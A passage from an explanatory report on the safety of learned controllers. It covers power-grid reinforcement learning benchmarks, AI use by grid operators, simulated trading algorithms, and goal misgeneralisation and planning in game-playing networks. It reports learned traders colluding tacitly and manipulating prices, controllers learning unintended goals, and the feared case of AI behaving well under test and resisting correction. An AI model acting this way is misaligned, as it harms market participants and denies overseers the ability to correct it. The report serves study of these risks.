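A controller could have prevented this by shifting 30 MW of generation to a plant inside the city, which would have reduced each line's load to 70 MW. After A disconnected, it would have needed to shift 40 MW, and after B also disconnected, 140 MW. In RL2Grid, a line disconnects after more than two steps of overload, so the controller has about ten minutes to act.

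Grid operators also try to ensure that the system can survive the failure of any single component, a standard known as N-1 security. The three lines can carry 210 MW without an overload, but only 140 MW if the grid must survive the loss of any one of them, because losing B or C would leave A carrying half the power. Leaving the other 70 MW unused looks wasteful on an ordinary day, so a controller that learned to minimise costs could use it and appear to perform well until a line failed.

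### The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. A US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had let trees grow too close to its lines and did not understand how vulnerable its system was. FirstEnergy's alarm software had also failed without its operators noticing, and the regional coordinator gave the utility too little support. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

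On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to the trade site Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW in a cascade lasting about 90 seconds. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

This cascade involved excessive voltage rather than overloaded lines. In findings published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, a 49-member expert panel blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power (which operators adjust to keep voltage steady), and rapid reductions in generators' output. Voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. AI is not among the official causes of either blackout.

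These events show how much damage a control failure could do. The 2003 blackout may have met the legal threshold for a catastrophe, although that threshold counts only property damage and loss, so some of the blackout's cost would not count toward it. A blackout would have to last much longer or spread much further to reach the global scale.

### Results in simulation

RTE, the French transmission operator, developed the Grid2Op simulator and used it for the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, held between 2019 and 2023. RL2Grid builds on the same simulator, with contributions from RTE and from grid operators in Britain and Germany. It has 39 tasks on seven versions of three grids, which have 14, 36 and 118 substations. The controller changes the grid's topology in 32 tasks and redispatches power in the other seven. Some versions include random line failures.

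Marchesini and colleagues tested standard reinforcement learning algorithms, with and without simple rules based on operators' practice. One rule is to do nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. Another is to restore the grid's original topology once the danger has passed. The table gives the best average survival in each test, where 1 means the grid ran for a whole month without collapsing.

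| Simulated grid | Topology, no added rules | Topology, with a rule | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 36 substations, random failures | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 118 substations, no random failures | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, random failures and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

On the easiest topology tasks, which had only 50 preselected actions, the best controllers ran the smallest grid for almost the whole month but kept the larger ones going for less than nine days. The human rules made a large difference. One algorithm's survival on the smallest grid rose from 0.07 to 0.86 when it had to act only on lines near their limits. Scores on the larger grids were low partly because each run used a general-purpose algorithm and had at most 48 hours of computing time.

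More specialised methods do better. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, the game-playing system, to search through sequences of grid actions before choosing one. Their best controller kept a 14-substation grid running for 98.43% of the available time, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. It needed about 40 million training steps, while another controller that achieved 91.8% needed about 100,000. A similar search method won the 2022 competition, though programs that used no reinforcement learning also reached the top three several times.

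The smallest benchmark is therefore close to solved, but real transmission networks have thousands of nodes. The University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces* describes another project that trains controllers in simulation. The project's leader, the computer scientist Eric Veith, considers field tests on a real power grid hardly feasible at present.

### What operators already use

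Learned models have entered some control rooms in a more limited role. Chubu Electric Power Grid, a Japanese company, has used one to help control voltage in the Nagano region since 16 May 2023. Growing solar power had made the voltage less steady, and the company's existing method made most corrections with transformers and other devices that wore out faster with frequent use. Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026), in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control*, explain that engineers calculated the best equipment settings for a year of past grid conditions and trained a model to reproduce them, rather than having it learn by trial and error. The model now assists operators, without replacing them, by giving them suitable settings based on live measurements.

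Data centre cooling has moved further towards automatic control. In 2016 Google introduced an AI system that recommended cooling settings to its staff, and reported cutting cooling energy by up to 40%. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that an AI system was controlling the cooling directly. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another data centre could achieve.

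It is unclear whether Google's system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as an example, because no public primary source establishes that it did. The survey does count a later project by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that this project saved about 9% and 13% of energy in live experiments at two commercial sites. The controller chose twelve equipment settings and which machines to switch on or off. Engineers could guarantee that its commands stayed within set limits, but not that temperatures would, because future temperatures could only be predicted.

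A cooling failure can overheat computers and interrupt critical services (*Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, 2023). The harm would depend on what those computers were doing and whether other sites could take over, so one cooling controller is very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe.

Utilities' other uses of AI mostly leave decisions to people. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. If that is right, a utility might struggle to find out whether AI contributed to an accident.

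### What the reward leaves out

In RL2Grid, the controller's reward at each step is:

R = αR_survive + βR_overload + ηR_cost

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, by Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, defines the reward as a weighted sum of three terms, with weights α = 1 and β = η = 0.5. R_survive rewards keeping the grid running. R_overload increases with the spare capacity on the lines and falls when they overload or disconnect. R_cost penalises redispatch and energy losses. Because the terms are added together, a policy can offset a worse overload by reducing redispatch or energy losses, and it gains nothing by protecting anything the formula omits.

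Wear on switches is one such omission. RL2Grid assigns almost no cost to topology changes, though it limits how often the controller can switch the same line. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge debate over how often operators can safely switch real equipment, and they found that successful controllers actively reconfigured the grid. Chubu's experience suggests that wear matters, because frequent adjustments there threatened to raise maintenance costs significantly.

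Adding terms to the reward can make training harder. Zetto and colleagues got their best result, 7,937 steps out of 8,064, with a simple reward for survival. With a reward that combined several objectives, they reached only 4,484. Developers therefore have a reason to choose rewards that leave out much of what operators care about.

Developers can instead impose separate limits, but this did not work well in RL2Grid. On the smallest grid, an algorithm that penalised violations of safety limits kept the grid running for less time and had worse overloads than the unconstrained algorithms. Marzari and colleagues had more success on a grid with six substations by repeatedly restarting training from situations in which the controller had previously acted unsafely.

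### Conditions missing from training

A grid keeps changing after a model is trained, as households install solar panels, companies build data centres and operators add lines. This distribution shift can make a model trained on one year of data less accurate, or cause goal misgeneralisation in a controller. Retraining on new data can also overwrite what the model learned earlier. Veith's group deals with this by converting the controller's policy into a decision tree, a series of explicit rules based on sensor readings. If the retrained controller departs from the earlier rules, the software can train it again on the old cases.

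Rare events are harder to cover because developers have to think of them first. The RL2Grid benchmark uses realistic but artificial data and disconnects lines at random, whereas N-1 security requires checking the loss of each component. Xie's review of the field, *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, finds that researchers often test AI in limited or idealised simulations that neglect sensor failures, communication delays and rare faults.

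The Iberian blackout shows how a simulation can leave out an important danger. The blackout involved excessive voltage, and ENTSO-E calls it the first event of its kind. RL2Grid's reward has no term for excessive voltage, so training on it would do little to teach controllers to prevent such an event. Zetto and colleagues also found that their controller learned fastest when its only measurements were the loads on the lines. Leaving out voltage improved its benchmark results, but it also meant that the controller could not have detected the rise in voltage.

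### Controllers that react to one another

Controllers that each work well alone can still cause a failure together. Suppose 20,000 home chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, have learned to wait for cheap electricity. When the price drops, they all start at once and add 140 megawatts of demand. If the price then rises in response, they may all stop together, and the cycle can repeat.

Veith's group studied a similar problem on a street in Vienna where many residents owned electric cars and might charge them after work. They trained one program to disrupt a simulated grid and another to protect it. The disruptive program quickly learned to exploit simultaneous charging, which forced the other to develop a defence. This kind of training can expose dangerous interactions that the developers did not think of, but only those that the simulator can reproduce.

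Conventional equipment can interact dangerously too. In the Iberian cascade, disconnecting a power station could protect it but make conditions worse for the rest of the grid. Learned controllers could add more such interactions, particularly if grids use many of them. Some researchers already propose dividing a large grid among several learned controllers, because a single controller would have too many possible actions to choose from.

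### Speed and human understanding

The main safety argument for learned control is that people cannot follow a fast cascade of failures. Veith says that during a major disturbance, operators receive a flood of warnings and have only seconds to make many decisions. A controller trained on millions of simulated emergencies might respond in time. It might also prevent some emergencies by finding a safer grid topology hours earlier.

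RL2Grid's controllers act every five minutes, and the whole Iberian cascade took less than a third of that time. These controllers could help relieve overloaded lines before a crisis, but their results provide almost no evidence about whether they could stop a cascade that has already begun. A human operator would often have time to review a proposed command in the five minutes between actions, so speed is a weak reason to remove the operator from such decisions.

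Learned control could also leave people less able to deal with an emergency, because operators who rarely run the grid themselves may lose the skill. Marzari and colleagues also say that operators cannot accept decisions they do not understand. Veith's decision trees may help, since engineers can check which sensor readings lead to which commands before using the controller. But a tree that engineers have time to study beforehand may still be too complicated to follow during an emergency.

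The 2003 blackout showed that people can lose track of a grid even when no AI is involved, so a learned controller should be compared with an operator using ordinary, imperfect software. A European research project involving staff from the French and Dutch grid operators favours combining learned controllers with human operators. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems that learn alongside human operators, as well as autonomous systems that people supervise.

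### Official guidance

Governments have begun advising infrastructure companies on these risks. The main document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 3 December 2025 with other US agencies and partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical systems such as dams, factories and power grids.

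According to the guidance, companies typically use predictive machine learning close to physical equipment and language models in their business systems. The AI closest to the machinery in these companies therefore usually has no language ability. The guidance also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

CISA and its partners advise companies to consider whether established technology would do the job before adopting AI. For companies that do use AI, they recommend testing it away from live equipment first, recording its inputs and outputs, and limiting its direct control of equipment without a person involved. They also recommend setting thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or human operators. These thresholds resemble a shield, a separate component that blocks unsafe commands, but they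 can take control away from the whole AI system.

Returning control to people works only if they can still run the system. The guidance warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate voltage readings. It also warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice. In a cascade lasting seconds, a manual fallback would probably come too late, so the automatic fallback would have to work without help from AI or people.

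## Trading algorithms that learn from profit and loss

Stock markets let programs act without human approval much more than power grids do. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) attribute 60–70% of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets to algorithmic trading based on machine learning. A fault in one trading program can cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour. Programs can also cause damage through their combined actions even when none is faulty, and simulations suggest this is harder to detect when they learn their strategies by trial and error.

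### Fixed rules and learned strategies

Much trading software follows rules that people wrote. A pension fund with a million shares to sell might use a program that sells a few thousand every minute, to keep the price from dropping too sharply. Even if the rule is bad, the fund's staff can read it and work out what the program will do in a falling market.

A trading program that uses reinforcement learning develops its own strategy from its profits and losses, so there is no written trading rule to read. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, the economist Itay Goldstein warns that studying each program alone is not enough, because each one learns from a market that includes other learning programs.

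It is unclear how many traders use such programs. The 60–70% figure covers machine learning in general, and Goldstein says that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) mentions one public example, a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved.

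### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Trading programs that follow fixed rules have already caused serious disruption. On 6 May 2010, US share prices, already falling, dropped another 5–6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. A joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator said a mutual fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

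High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. In one 14-second period the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused futures trading for five seconds, and futures prices began to recover.

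Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. on 6 May 2010, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% higher or lower than moments earlier. Exchanges later cancelled them. The causes of the crash are still disputed, and US prosecutors argued that a British trader's deceptive orders had contributed.

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital had a simpler problem because a technician had failed to install new software on one of its eight servers. That server ran obsolete code, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted the completed ones. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. Its staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

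Investigators could identify the instructions behind Knight's loss and the fund company's sales, but a program that has learned its strategy may contain no such instructions.

### How Q-learning works

Most of the simulated traders in this research use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a number, Q, for every combination of situation and action. Q is its current estimate of what the action will pay in that situation. After each action, it updates the estimate. In the one-step case, where an action has no effect on later rounds, the update is:

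Q ← Q + a(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the program has just received and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If Q is 10, the reward is 20 and a is 0.1, then Q becomes 11. A higher learning rate gives more weight to recent results and less to older ones. When actions do affect later rounds, the update also includes the estimated value of the situation the action leads to.

The program usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes it explores by choosing at random. Designers typically make exploration less frequent as training goes on. In the experiment by Anand and colleagues, the probability of exploring in round t was 0.99999 to the power t, which fell to one half after about 69,000 rounds and to less than 1% by the end of training at round 500,000.

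### The hot stove effect

Each update changes only the estimate for the action the program took. This causes problems when a good action occasionally has a very bad result. In the table's invented example, a program decides whether to hold a share in a fund or redeem it for cash. The learning rate is 0.1, and holding pays nothing if the fund defaults.

| Event | Estimated value of holding | Estimated value of redeeming | Next choice |
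|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.8 | Hold |
| Fund defaults | 0.9 + 0.1(0 − 0.9) = 0.81 | 0.8 | Hold |
| Fund defaults again | 0.81 + 0.1(0 − 0.81) = 0.729 | 0.8 | Redeem |

Holding may still be the better choice. If the fund pays 1 nine times out of ten, holding pays 0.9 on average. But the program now redeems, so it learns nothing new about holding unless it happens to hold at random. It would need three successful random attempts in a row to raise its estimate for holding back above 0.8, and those attempts become rarer as exploration declines and stop when it ends.

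The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because a program that overestimates the value of holding keeps holding, and the results lower its estimate. The errors that persist are therefore mostly overly cautious ones. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

### A simulated run on a fund

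Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper first issued in 2025, tested what happens when many investors learn this way. Their simulated fund had 50 investors, of whom 30 could redeem early. Redeeming paid 1. Staying paid:

(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

W is the number of investors who redeem, and θ measures the strength of the economic fundamentals, up to a maximum of 1. The fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, so every redemption hurts the investors who stay. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems but only about 0.79 if the other 29 do, so each investor does best by doing what the others do. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is always better, and when it is above about 0.77, staying is better even if everyone else redeems.

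When the fund was certain to pay this return, the Q-learning investors behaved sensibly. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The researchers then introduced default risk by making θ the probability that the fund paid anything, while keeping the average return the same. In theory, this should not have changed the investors' choices, but they all redeemed whenever θ was below roughly 0.85. At 0.8, they would have earned 1.6 on average if they had all stayed, but they redeemed and received 1.

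Anand and colleagues also ran the experiment with 30 copies of the language model DeepSeek-R1. None redeemed when fundamentals were strong, and default risk made almost no difference. In the middle range, where the best choice depended on what the others did, the copies disagreed despite identical instructions. Their written reasoning showed that they had formed different expectations about one another, but the researchers had to infer the learners' behaviour from their updates.

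Further tests supported the hot stove explanation. When a defaulting fund still paid 0.75, with the average return unchanged, the level of θ at which the learners switched from redeeming to staying fell by about 0.2. Slower learning only postponed the run. With θ at 0.8, the learners first learned to stay and later drifted towards redeeming. In a version without default risk, each learner received a slightly different signal about the economy, and only some of them redeemed. Differences in what the learners observe may therefore keep a run from spreading to all of them.

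Learning programs can affect the returns they learn from. *Trading against Algorithms* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2025) models a market in which a Q-learning algorithm trades with rational investors. Its purchases move the price, the price determines its return, and the return determines how much it buys next. This feedback alone makes the market's volatility change over time.

### Collusion without communication

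The hot stove effect harmed the simulated fund investors, but a similar bias can make traders richer at other people's expense. Dou and colleagues simulated a market with two traders who know what an asset is really worth. Other participants trade at random or pay little attention to information, and a market maker sets the price.

Suppose an asset costs $100, the two informed traders know it is worth $112, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. The first two rows below show the results of the paper's formulas for competition and for a perfect cartel.

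| Behaviour | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 400 | $108 | $1,600 |
| Perfect cartel | 300 | $106 | $1,800 |
| One trader breaks ranks | 450 and 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

Two traders earn more if both buy less, but each could gain in the short run by buying more. People normally need an agreement to hold back. The Q-learning traders had no agreement and could not send messages, yet when there was little random trading, their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the way to a perfect cartel's profits.

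The programs earned the extra profit by learning a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously when the last price was close to what restrained trading would produce, and aggressively when it was much further away. To test this, the researchers forced one program to place a larger order. That program made more money in that round, but both programs then traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the last price from the information the programs used, the extra profit disappeared.

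Heavy random trading makes prices too noisy for this strategy. The programs still earned more than competitive profits, through what the researchers call over-pruning. A program that places a large order can lose a lot if random buyers push the price up at the same moment. After a few such losses, it stops trying large orders. Both programs end up trading cautiously, which happens to raise both programs' profits. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively, the other did not react.

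Adding more traders reduced collusion only in the market with little random trading. As the number of informed traders rose from two to nine, collusion through price triggers weakened once there were at least four, but collusion through over-pruning grew stronger. Under both kinds of collusion, prices reflected less information and other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price.

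### Manipulating prices

In a follow-up, the same team gave the algorithms a planning module to account for how an order would affect later prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market that includes trend followers, who buy when prices rise. After good news, the algorithms bought heavily at the same time. The trend followers joined in and helped push the price above the asset's real value. The algorithms then sold together and profited as the price fell back, which Goldstein (2026) calls a "crash-like reversal".

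This is harder than ordinary collusion because each trader gains by selling before the others once a bubble is large, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a trader who stopped cooperating. The planning algorithms still learned to coordinate without communicating, while the simpler Q-learning programs did not produce this pattern. The result depends on strong trend-following and on limits to how much other investors can bet against the bubble. It is still more worrying for financial stability than the earlier result, because the algorithms make prices swing instead of just taking a larger share of the profits.

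### Why rules about intent miss this

Regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent before treating traders' behaviour as collusion. Goldstein explains that this made sense because it was thought very hard for people to sustain a cartel without talking. Learning programs can reach the same result without exchanging messages, and an investigator who inspected one would find a table of estimated payoffs. Over-pruning leaves even less evidence, because the programs do not respond to each other and have just stopped placing large orders.

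Some critics reply that collusion requires an agreement. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, complains that Dou and colleagues use forms of the word "collusion" 322 times while denying any "agreement, communication, or intent." *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) similarly notes recent arguments that high algorithmic prices are distinct from collusion. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but other investors lose the same amount either way.

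Regulators could instead look at results, such as unusually high profits or poor liquidity, but a trader may also earn high profits by having better information. In the simulation, removing the last price from the programs' inputs made it possible to tell the two explanations apart, though a regulator would need access to a firm's software to repeat that test.

### What small simulations leave out

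*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) found no evidence of collusion when two market makers trained to seek profit competed. Market makers offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Adding a rival trained to reduce the first agent's profit narrowed the average gap between these prices from 4.96 to 4.01, which benefits other traders.

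Wang and colleagues suggest that collusion did not appear because a random process set the market price, which the agents could not influence. The agents also could not observe each other, and one had finished learning before the other began, so neither had much opportunity to learn a punishment that the other would respond to. Their result fits Dou and colleagues' finding that price-trigger collusion disappears when traders cannot use past prices to monitor each other. It shows that learning alone is not enough to produce collusion, but does not rule out collusion in markets where large traders move prices.

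There are stronger reasons to doubt that the simulated collusion is common in practice. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes research in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market. It also finds little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices. Other work found no collusion among Q-learning programs that explored enough.

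Training time is another obstacle. The programs in the study by Dou and colleagues needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on stable strategies, which would take about 230 days to nearly 1,600 years at one decision per second. A program making a thousand decisions per second could finish in about six hours to 19 months, but a real market would probably change in the meantime. Firms can train programs in simulations instead, though the strategies might not work in real markets.

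Better learning could also undo over-pruning. With heavy random trading, the extra profits almost vanished when both programs used a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01, because each loss had less influence. Dou and colleagues argue that firms might still settle on cruder algorithms, since they would all earn less if they all improved their algorithms. But a firm whose rival uses a crude algorithm has a strong incentive to upgrade its own.

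Goldstein is more confident that the results apply to real markets, partly because the algorithms cannot distinguish a laboratory from a market. Even if that is true, a real market has many more participants, and people can switch off a program that is losing money.

### Circuit breakers and pre-trade limits

Some safeguards work even if nobody knows why a program is making its trades. A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, as does a 13% fall. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The fall in 2010 did not reach the market-wide threshold, which was then 10%, so regulators also introduced price limits for individual shares. If a share's price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

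Circuit breakers pause trading, which gives people time to check whether a price makes sense and to offer to buy. The pause also interrupts the feedback between programs, as the five-second halt did in 2010. Anand and colleagues recommend circuit breakers partly because they work with any kind of AI.

Trading pauses can also cause problems. During the August 2015 crash, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times in one day, which made the funds harder to value. In January 2016 China suspended a new market-wide circuit breaker after four days, amid complaints that investors were rushing to sell before it halted trading. A learning program might discover the same tactic, although none of these experiments tested that.

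Pre-trade limits check each order before it reaches the exchange. A broker's software can reject an order that is too large, is too far from the current price or appears to be a duplicate, and can block all further orders once a firm has committed too much money. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring such controls. It later fined Knight $12 million for breaking that rule, because the firm's controls had failed to stop its faulty server. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a limit that worked within the first minute could have prevented most of the damage.

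Limits on order size and circuit breakers would do little about collusion. The colluding programs in the simulations placed smaller orders than competing traders would, so their orders would fall within the limit, and collusion need not move prices sharply enough to trigger a circuit breaker. Circuit breakers on an exchange also don't stop investors from withdrawing money directly from a fund. The fund would have to delay or suspend withdrawals to slow a run like the one in the simulation.

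### How large a market failure could be

A trading failure could plausibly cost more than $1 billion, the legal threshold for a catastrophe, though it is uncertain whether a fall in share prices would count as the kind of property loss the law covers. The harm can also be smaller than the headline figure. The flash crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in share value, but most of it returned the same day. Knight lost less than half the threshold amount, and part of that money went to the firms on the other side of its trades.

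Even a much larger crash need not damage the wider economy. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% in one day, partly because fixed-rule programs sold more as prices fell, yet no recession followed. The 2008 financial crisis was far more destructive. Some estimates of lost US output alone exceed $10 trillion, which would meet the global threshold. But trading algorithms were not the main cause of that damage, which built up over months and years through bad mortgage lending and banks that could no longer borrow.

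A market failure would therefore probably have to spread to banks and other lenders to become a global catastrophe, so the simulated run on a fund is more relevant than the collusion results. Anand and colleagues say their findings also apply to bank runs and attacks on currencies, where each investor has a reason to leave if others are leaving. They also describe a model by Danielsson and Uthemann in which AI's speed and reliance on common data make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that a market able to absorb random mistakes may be unable to absorb the same mistake made by many programs.

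The evidence for this route is still theoretical. In August 2026 the economist Markus Brunnermeier warned central bankers that AI trading could increase volatility and undermine monetary policy. The OECD incident database's entry on the warning, *Princeton Economist Warns of AI Risks to Financial Markets at Jackson Hole* (2026), records no actual harm. A global catastrophe would require many large investors to let similar programs control withdrawals. The institutions losing money would have to be too important or too indebted to fail safely. Central banks would also have to fail to contain the damage, although they can lend to a troubled bank while its managers and regulators work out what went wrong.

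## Goals, planning and deception in systems without language

The simulated traders behaved like a cartel without exchanging messages or intending to cooperate, but people who fear losing control of AI worry about a system that does more than this. It would acquire an aim its developers did not intend, plan how to achieve it, behave well during testing, and resist correction. If the system were powerful enough, the result could be a global catastrophe. Small game-playing networks have already learned unintended goals and made plans without language, and even simpler programs have behaved differently when tested. Resisting correction takes knowledge that today's systems without language mostly lack.

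### Learning the wrong goal

The best-known experiments on goal misgeneralisation use CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it from the pixels on the screen. The character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character still dodged the enemies but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

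The network never states a goal, so the researchers had to define one by behaviour. Their definition compares two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. One is p_agt(τ), the probability that a system maximising some reward would take that path. The other is p_dev(τ), the probability that a policy with no particular aim would take it. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the system earns a low reward in the new conditions and, on average:

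p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

A character that skilfully reaches the wrong place meets this condition, but one that gets stuck against a wall doesn't. A system can therefore have a goal in this sense without words or awareness. The same behaviour may fit several goals. The CoinRun network might have learned to move right or to find the tall wall at the end, and only further tests showed that "move right" was the better explanation.

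Moving right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every training level, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the network to learn to find coins anywhere. Varying the training levels therefore helps, but developers have to know which details to vary.

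*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why training may not remove a wrong goal if it very rarely conflicts with the right one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different actions in one training level in 1,000. A system that pursues the wrong goal and fails all those levels loses at most 0.001 from its average score. Training that gets only within 0.001 of the best possible average could therefore produce such a system.

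Their alternative is to train against the system's worst cases, measured by regret:

regret = best possible score on a level − the system's score on that level

A second program repeatedly selects levels where the regret is large. If the character ignores the coin, the program will select levels where the coin has moved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to optimal on this measure cannot misgeneralise on the available levels. In experiments on simple grid worlds, existing versions of the method did better than standard training but still sometimes failed. The proof assumes that developers can simulate the situations that would reveal misgeneralisation and that the reward is correct in them. A power grid simulator whose reward ignores excessive voltage would not meet the second assumption.

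More recent work has examined how a system's training history affects its goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Most then had a second period of training with a different object. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had never appeared in training, and gave each object a score, much like a chess rating:

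P(agent chooses A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. In about 90% of the pairs the researchers held back, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The agents had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although their training had never required them to choose between two.

The agents also kept their preferences from the first period of training after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. A controller retrained for a new purpose might likewise keep part of its old one. It is hard to guess which features will matter. Brown and Young's agents usually cared more about shape than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young built a model that predicts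 an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, but they tested it only in small mazes.

### Planning without words

An unintended goal is more dangerous in a system that can plan. The clearest evidence of planning without language comes from systems that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. The character can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

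DRC, a type of network introduced in 2019, plays Sokoban as though it were planning, although its designers gave it neither a planning procedure nor a model of the game's rules. For example, it solves more puzzles if it has extra time before its first move. But it might instead have learned many rules of thumb that produce behavior resembling planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside the network (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

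They used probes, which are small models trained to read a particular fact out of a network's internal activity. In each of its three layers, the DRC network holds 32 numbers for every square on the board. A probe gives each possible answer a score:

score of answer k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers and w_k is a list of weights the probe learned for answer k. For each answer, the probe multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the answer with the highest score. One kind of probe predicted whether the character would step onto a square later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

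A probe had only 160 adjustable numbers (32 weights for each of five answers), too few to solve the puzzle itself. Similar probes given only the visible board did far worse. The network's internal activity therefore contained information about its future moves that was not easy to read from the board.

A network may hold information that it doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

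| Edited plan | Success in layer 1 | Success in layer 2 | Success in layer 3 | Success of random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The character's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The network evidently used these plans to choose its moves. In some puzzles, the plan also appeared to start with an obvious route and switch to a longer one because the first was blocked. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the character stand still for five steps.

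*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied the same type of network on harder puzzles. The researchers' probes predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The character sometimes paced in circles before making an irreversible move. The plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so pacing gave the network more time to compute. Training rewarded this behaviour, which nobody had programmed, because better plans solved more puzzles. The researchers found no sign that the network compared several complete plans and chose the best, though they had low confidence in that result.

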